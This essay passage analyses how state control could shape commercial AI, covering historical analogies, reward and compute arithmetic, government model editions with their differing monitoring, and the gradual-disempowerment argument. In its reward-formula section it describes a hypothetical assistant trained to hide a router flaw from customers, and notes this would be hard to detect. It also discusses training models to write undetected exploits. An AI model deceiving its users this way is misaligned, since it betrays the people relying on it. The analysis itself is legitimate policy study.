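AI also changes at least as fast as chips did. It keeps getting cheaper for rivals to match an older model, so a model that a government kept to itself would soon lose its advantage. The Pentagon's long weapons programmes left it with outdated chips, and a state AI project run the same way could fall behind too. But a government that expects AI to speed up AI development may conclude that even a short lead is very valuable, and fast change would then be a reason to take control.

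AI differs from both groups because the coding skill that businesses pay for can also make a model good at hacking, as it did with Mythos. Calculator chips couldn't be used to attack anyone, and encryption made spying harder but wasn't a weapon. A state therefore has a stronger reason to control the commercial product itself than it had with chips. Nuclear technology could also serve both purposes, producing electricity or plutonium, but power stations had far fewer buyers and officials could count the reactors.

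AI also differs from chips, GPS and encryption in that it started under commercial control. Those cases show why a government might relax its control of a technology, but the same reasons may not stop a government from taking control of one. Radio is the only case here in which the American state took over a working private industry, and it did so during a war.

### Were the cases chosen to suit the conclusion?

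These are famous cases with known outcomes, so someone could have chosen the conditions afterwards to fit them. The table's six past cases are also too few to test the conditions properly, because five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Nor do the conditions always match the outcomes. The American state had complete control of the key input for GPS and still gave civilians a better signal.

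Histories of technology also leave out the secrets that governments have kept successfully. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before American researchers published it, but the agency didn't admit this until 1997. We know about it partly because outsiders made the same discovery. States have kept control of stealth aircraft for decades, but hardly any civilians want one, so these aircraft are consistent with the pattern but don't test it. A counterexample would be a technology that millions of people wanted but a government kept mainly for military use for a long time. Nuclear power before 1954 comes closest, but few people were asking for reactors when they could already buy electricity.

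A state can lose or give up control of a technology during an intense rivalry. The US government's share of chip sales fell from 100% to 37% in six years, during which the United States nearly went to war with the Soviet Union over Cuba and fought in Vietnam. Congress also let private companies own nuclear reactors in 1954, during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Changes within a single case are stronger evidence than differences between cases, because the country and its institutions stay the same.

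GPS and encryption are weaker evidence on that point. The government relaxed both policies after the Soviet Union collapsed and before officials saw China as an equal rival, so they could give more weight to exports and civilian users. They might have decided differently in the 1960s. Civilian demand and foreign competition helped to open up both technologies, but neither case shows whether they would have been enough if the government had faced a rival as strong as China is now.

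## Would state control change what AI systems optimize, or only who may use them?

The US Navy's choice of reactor still affected civilian power stations decades later, because the Navy made it while engineers were still developing the technology. When the military degraded the civilian GPS signal, it only made an existing system less useful to the public. A government in control of AI could likewise change what developers train their models to do, or leave training alone and decide who gets the models.

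### How state control could reach training

The most expensive way for a state to change what AI systems optimize is to choose which capabilities get compute. Most of a new model's general ability comes from pretraining, which produces a base model. A ministry that wanted a model with deep knowledge of power-station control systems might need the developer to collect unusual data and devote part of a very large training run to it. Customers could still use a version built on the same base model, but it would be worse at whatever the developer had left out to make room, and the developer could fix that only with more training.

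The second way is to choose the tasks and scores used after pretraining. For example, the developer might give the model a program with a security flaw and reward it either for repairing the flaw or for writing an attack that exploits it without anyone noticing. The model has to find the flaw in both cases, so much of what it learns is the same. The developer can also train two copies of one base model with different scores and sell one to the public. The cost depends mainly on the tasks, since realistic military exercises may need classified data and staff with security clearances.

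A state might instead get a share of the score for the model that everyone uses. Suppose the developer rewards each answer with

R = (1 − w) × C + w × S,

where C is how highly customers rate the answer, S is how highly the state rates it, and w is the state's weight, from 0 to 1. A customer asks the assistant to check a router in which the state wants to keep a flaw open. An honest answer gets 10 from customers and 0 from the state. An answer that hides the flaw gets 2 from customers, who often find out, and 9 from the state. With these invented numbers, honesty earns more reward as long as w is below 8/17, or about 47%. The state could have a large say in training and still not change this answer.

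If customers hardly ever find out, they might rate the dishonest answer 9.5. Honesty then scores higher only if w is below about 5%. So a state with a little influence over training would change the model's behavior mainly where customers can't tell the difference, and outsiders would struggle to detect those changes too. The formula treats each answer separately, but training a real model on one task also affects how it behaves on others. Training a model to deceive people about routers might make it less honest about other things, and customers might notice that.

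Changing a model's rules of behaviour in post-training is usually much cheaper than training a new model, because the developer keeps the base model and its skills. Perplexity did this to DeepSeek-R1, which it had not built. A consumer version can easily exist alongside the state's version, unless the state forbids it.

Setting whose orders prevail can take even less compute, since a contract clause requires none and a standing instruction is only a few lines of text. But users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions, so a state that wanted its orders to win every time would also want the developer to train that priority into the model. Doing this to the public version would put sales at risk, because foreign buyers would have good reason to leave if they learned that another government's orders outranked theirs. American software companies warned of a similar loss of foreign customers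 during the key escrow dispute.

### What the government editions show

Developers already sell separate versions of their models to governments. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes the head of Anthropic's public sector business calling them "custom-built". According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they refuse less often than the public models when working with classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better.

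The first of these differences is a change in trained behaviour, and the other three are capabilities. Anthropic used feedback from government agencies to build the models, so a state influenced both behaviour and capabilities. Anthropic hasn't said how much less Claude Gov refuses or what the extra training cost. But its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which normally costs far less than pretraining another one.

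The two editions also have different safeguards. The commercial service can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't affect what the model does. The written rules may differ too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written for the company's general-access models and acknowledges that it doesn't fully fit some specialized models, which may well include Claude Gov.

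Anthropic told the court that it had not trained or tested any Claude model, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare. To get a model that could do this reliably, the Pentagon would have needed influence over training tasks and scoring as well as terms of use.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company says it doesn't supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It says it runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update, and doesn't install them on equipment in the field. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI lists restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a ban on high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores.

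If that description is accurate, OpenAI kept more technical control over its Pentagon models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. This is odd, because the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic would interfere with a model during an operation. It also means a government can accept the behaviour a developer trains into a model, and even the developer's filters, when the overall terms suit it.

The government editions for office work seem even closer to the public ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* announced a "custom ChatGPT" for the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon launched it as ChatGPT Mil on 31 August, alongside an edition of Grok. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* describes ChatGPT Mil as offering features of the commercial service, such as chat and file handling, in a secure environment. The Pentagon expects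 staff to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Neither report mentions different training, so "custom" may refer mostly to where the software runs and how the Pentagon protects it.

More than 1.7 million people had used the platform by then, most of them probably for the same kind of paperwork that insurance company staff do.

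Anthropic also sells the same models to both kinds of customer. In September 2026 it put Fable 5.1, the latest version of its public model, on its Claude for Government platform, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. It also planned to offer Mythos and Opus on classified systems. These accounts all come from companies trying to sell the products, and a secret edition could differ in unpublished ways. But every model they describe is an adapted commercial model rather than one built for the state from the start.

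### Splitting a fixed compute budget

Whether the state and customers compete depends on how much of the development work can serve both. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute for its next generation of models. If it serves only customers, it spends 90 on the base model and 10 on post-training.

If the state wants its own edition, the developer can spend 80 units on one base model and 10 on post-training each edition. The state might also choose what the developer does with 30 of those 80 units. If 90% of that work is also useful to customers, they benefit from 77 of the 80 units. If only 10% is, they benefit from 53. The state might instead insist on a completely separate model, perhaps because it wants secret data in pretraining. Each side then gets a base model trained with 40 units.

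To turn lost compute into lost time, we can use the estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If B is the base-model compute that is useful to customers, and the budget stays the same, they wait an extra

8 × log₂(90 / B) months

for the model they would otherwise have had.

| Arrangement | Base-model compute useful to customers | Delay for customers |
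|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 90 | None |
| One base model, two editions | 80 | 1.4 months |
| The state directs 30 units, mostly to skills that customers want too | 77 | 1.8 months |
| The state directs 30 units, mostly to skills that customers don't want | 53 | 6.1 months |
| Separate base models | 40 | 9.4 months |

Making a second edition for the state takes little away from customers, because both editions use the same base model and copying it is almost free. The conflict between the state and customers becomes serious when the state wants skills that are useless to everyone else, or won't share a model at all.

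In practice, the overlap between what states and businesses want from AI seems large. Businesses paid for the coding skill that made Mythos good at hacking, and a bank could use a model that is better at reading cybersecurity data. But a model that was unusually good at jamming radar or steering missiles would be much less useful to a bank. A state can also provide its own compute. If it added 30 units to the developer's 100 and used only those 30, customers would lose nothing, apart from any effect on the supply of chips.

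Customers can share a trained model with the state, but they compete with it for the chips that run the model. If a ministry took a fifth of a developer's capacity during a crisis, customers would face queues or higher prices until the crisis ended, but the model itself would not change. Redirecting pretraining would affect customers for as long as they used the resulting model, and possibly longer if the developer built its successors on the same data and research.

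### Do governments want what their citizens want?

Even if a state took over training, AI might not move far from what people want, so S could be close to C in the formula above. People get security collectively, through taxes and votes. If a government used compute to defend power stations because voters wanted that, it would be acting on a preference that software sales don't show.

Elected governments also have strong reasons to care about consumers. Voters tend to punish a government when the economy does badly, and tax revenue falls when people earn less. A president who kept the best models for the armed forces would have to defend the slower growth that followed. President Trump's concern that AI rules might destroy economic value suggests he is thinking about prosperity.

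However, elections are a crude way to find out what people want. A voter makes one choice every few years that covers everything from schools to defense, and can't use it to ask for a better coding assistant. Elections might stop a government from ruining consumer AI, but they couldn't replace the detailed information that a developer gets from sales.

A less comforting view is that security agencies have aims of their own. An intelligence agency is responsible for only one part of the public interest. Its officials can lose their jobs over an attack they failed to prevent, but hardly anyone will blame them for a useful product that never reached the market. Secrecy also makes it hard for voters to object. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years. Congress ended this in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden, an employee of one of the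 agency's contractors, broke the law to reveal it in 2013.

However, some members of Congress had known about the programme and supported it. Elected politicians sometimes agree with security officials, and the public may be divided as well.

Government agencies also disagree with each other. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a security flaw or keep it for spying. Under rules published in 2017, the Commerce and Treasury departments take part along with the intelligence agencies. In the router example, Commerce and Treasury might speak for the companies that want the flaw fixed. While the military was degrading GPS, the Coast Guard was building stations to correct it. State control would therefore put security aims first only if the security agencies usually won these arguments. They would be more likely to win during a war, or if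 other departments had few seats on the body that decided AI policy.

### Would a state with advanced AI still need its people?

Both of these views assume that a government can't ignore its citizens for long. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could make that assumption false. They think states serve people partly because of explicit mechanisms such as voting, and partly because states need people to work, pay taxes, staff their offices and fight their wars. They suspect that this need matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a state without it.

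Some historical evidence suggests that states do more for citizens whose work and military service they need. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil money need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them, while using the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

AI could then remove the need one part at a time. Profits from AI could replace taxes on wages, and AI systems could do the work of officials. Machines could take over much of the work of soldiers and police. This may be the most important change, because human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government has to keep them and their families reasonably content. AI surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they began. Elections could continue, but they would matter less if politicians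 relied on AI systems to draft laws and explain what those laws meant.

This could happen without anyone planning it, because each step might save money or improve a service. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to speed the process up, because a country that kept people in charge of its defence or economic planning might fall behind one that didn't. Great-power rivalry could therefore weaken citizens' influence even if no government took over an AI developer.

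The argument also challenges Matthew Barnett's forecast. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy and pay for work is about 60%. Most people can influence what companies make because they earn money by working. If AI took their jobs and they owned little, their preferences would count for less in the market as well as in politics. The increase in everyone's wealth that Barnett forecasts depends on people having a share in what AI produces.

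A government could provide that share by taxing AI companies and paying the money out. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could backfire, because people would live on payments from a state that no longer depends on them. The payment in Bernie Sanders's plan, just over $1,000, is too small to have this effect, but one that replaced most people's wages could.

### Replies to the argument

Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners have working children, and workers expect to be old one day. There is also no precedent for a democracy that needs almost none of its citizens.

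Norway was a democracy before it found a great deal of oil, and it is still one that serves its people well, so good institutions may survive a windfall if they are in place first. But Norway still needs and taxes its workers, and AI could replace far more of what citizens contribute than oil did.

Another reply is that if most citizens owned shares in AI companies, a tax on those companies' profits would still be a tax on citizens, who would have the money and the motive to resist a bad government. The strength of this reply depends on how widely people own the shares and whether they can vote them, and many people currently own none.

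As remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much of the economy and of public decision-making AI has taken over, and require people to oversee critical decisions. They also suggest AI "delegates" to represent individuals in debates that move too fast for them. They regard restrictions on AI mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may lose ground to countries that don't. International agreement would help, but it is hard to get from governments that fear each other.

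Timing may matter more than any of these replies. In 2026 the American government still relies on human taxpayers, soldiers and voters, so if it took control of AI soon, it would still have to keep them satisfied. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger case about what such a government might do later, once AI had replaced much of their work. Even then, the paper doesn't show that state security would become the new target. A state that no longer needed its people might put security first, particularly if it still had a powerful rival, but it might equally serve a small group of owners or officials.

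### Limit, priority or replacement?

Claude Gov is the best evidence that a state can change what developers train a model to do. But the state changed only its own edition, which it obtained as a customer. Anthropic's work on agencies' requests might count as giving the state priority if it delayed products for other customers, but there is no sign that it did. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on refusals may also affect government editions, but it doesn't require developers to change the public ones.

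Most of the other American measures are limits. The stricter filter on Fable after the June order restricted what customers could get from the product, and export controls restrict who may buy it. The clearest cases of the state getting priority are the early access to new models and the compute for government research that Anthropic promised in June. Both benefit the state, but neither has visibly changed what Anthropic builds for everyone else.

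State interests come close to replacing consumer preferences only in Chinese chatbots, on the political subjects where the state's content rules override the user's request. No American developer is publicly known to have trained a general product to work against its buyers for the government's benefit.

That absence is better evidence about capabilities than about behaviour. If a leading developer moved a third of its pretraining to skills that only a ministry wanted, its products could fall months behind competitors' products, and customers would notice. But a model that misled a few customers about a router could otherwise look identical to competing models.
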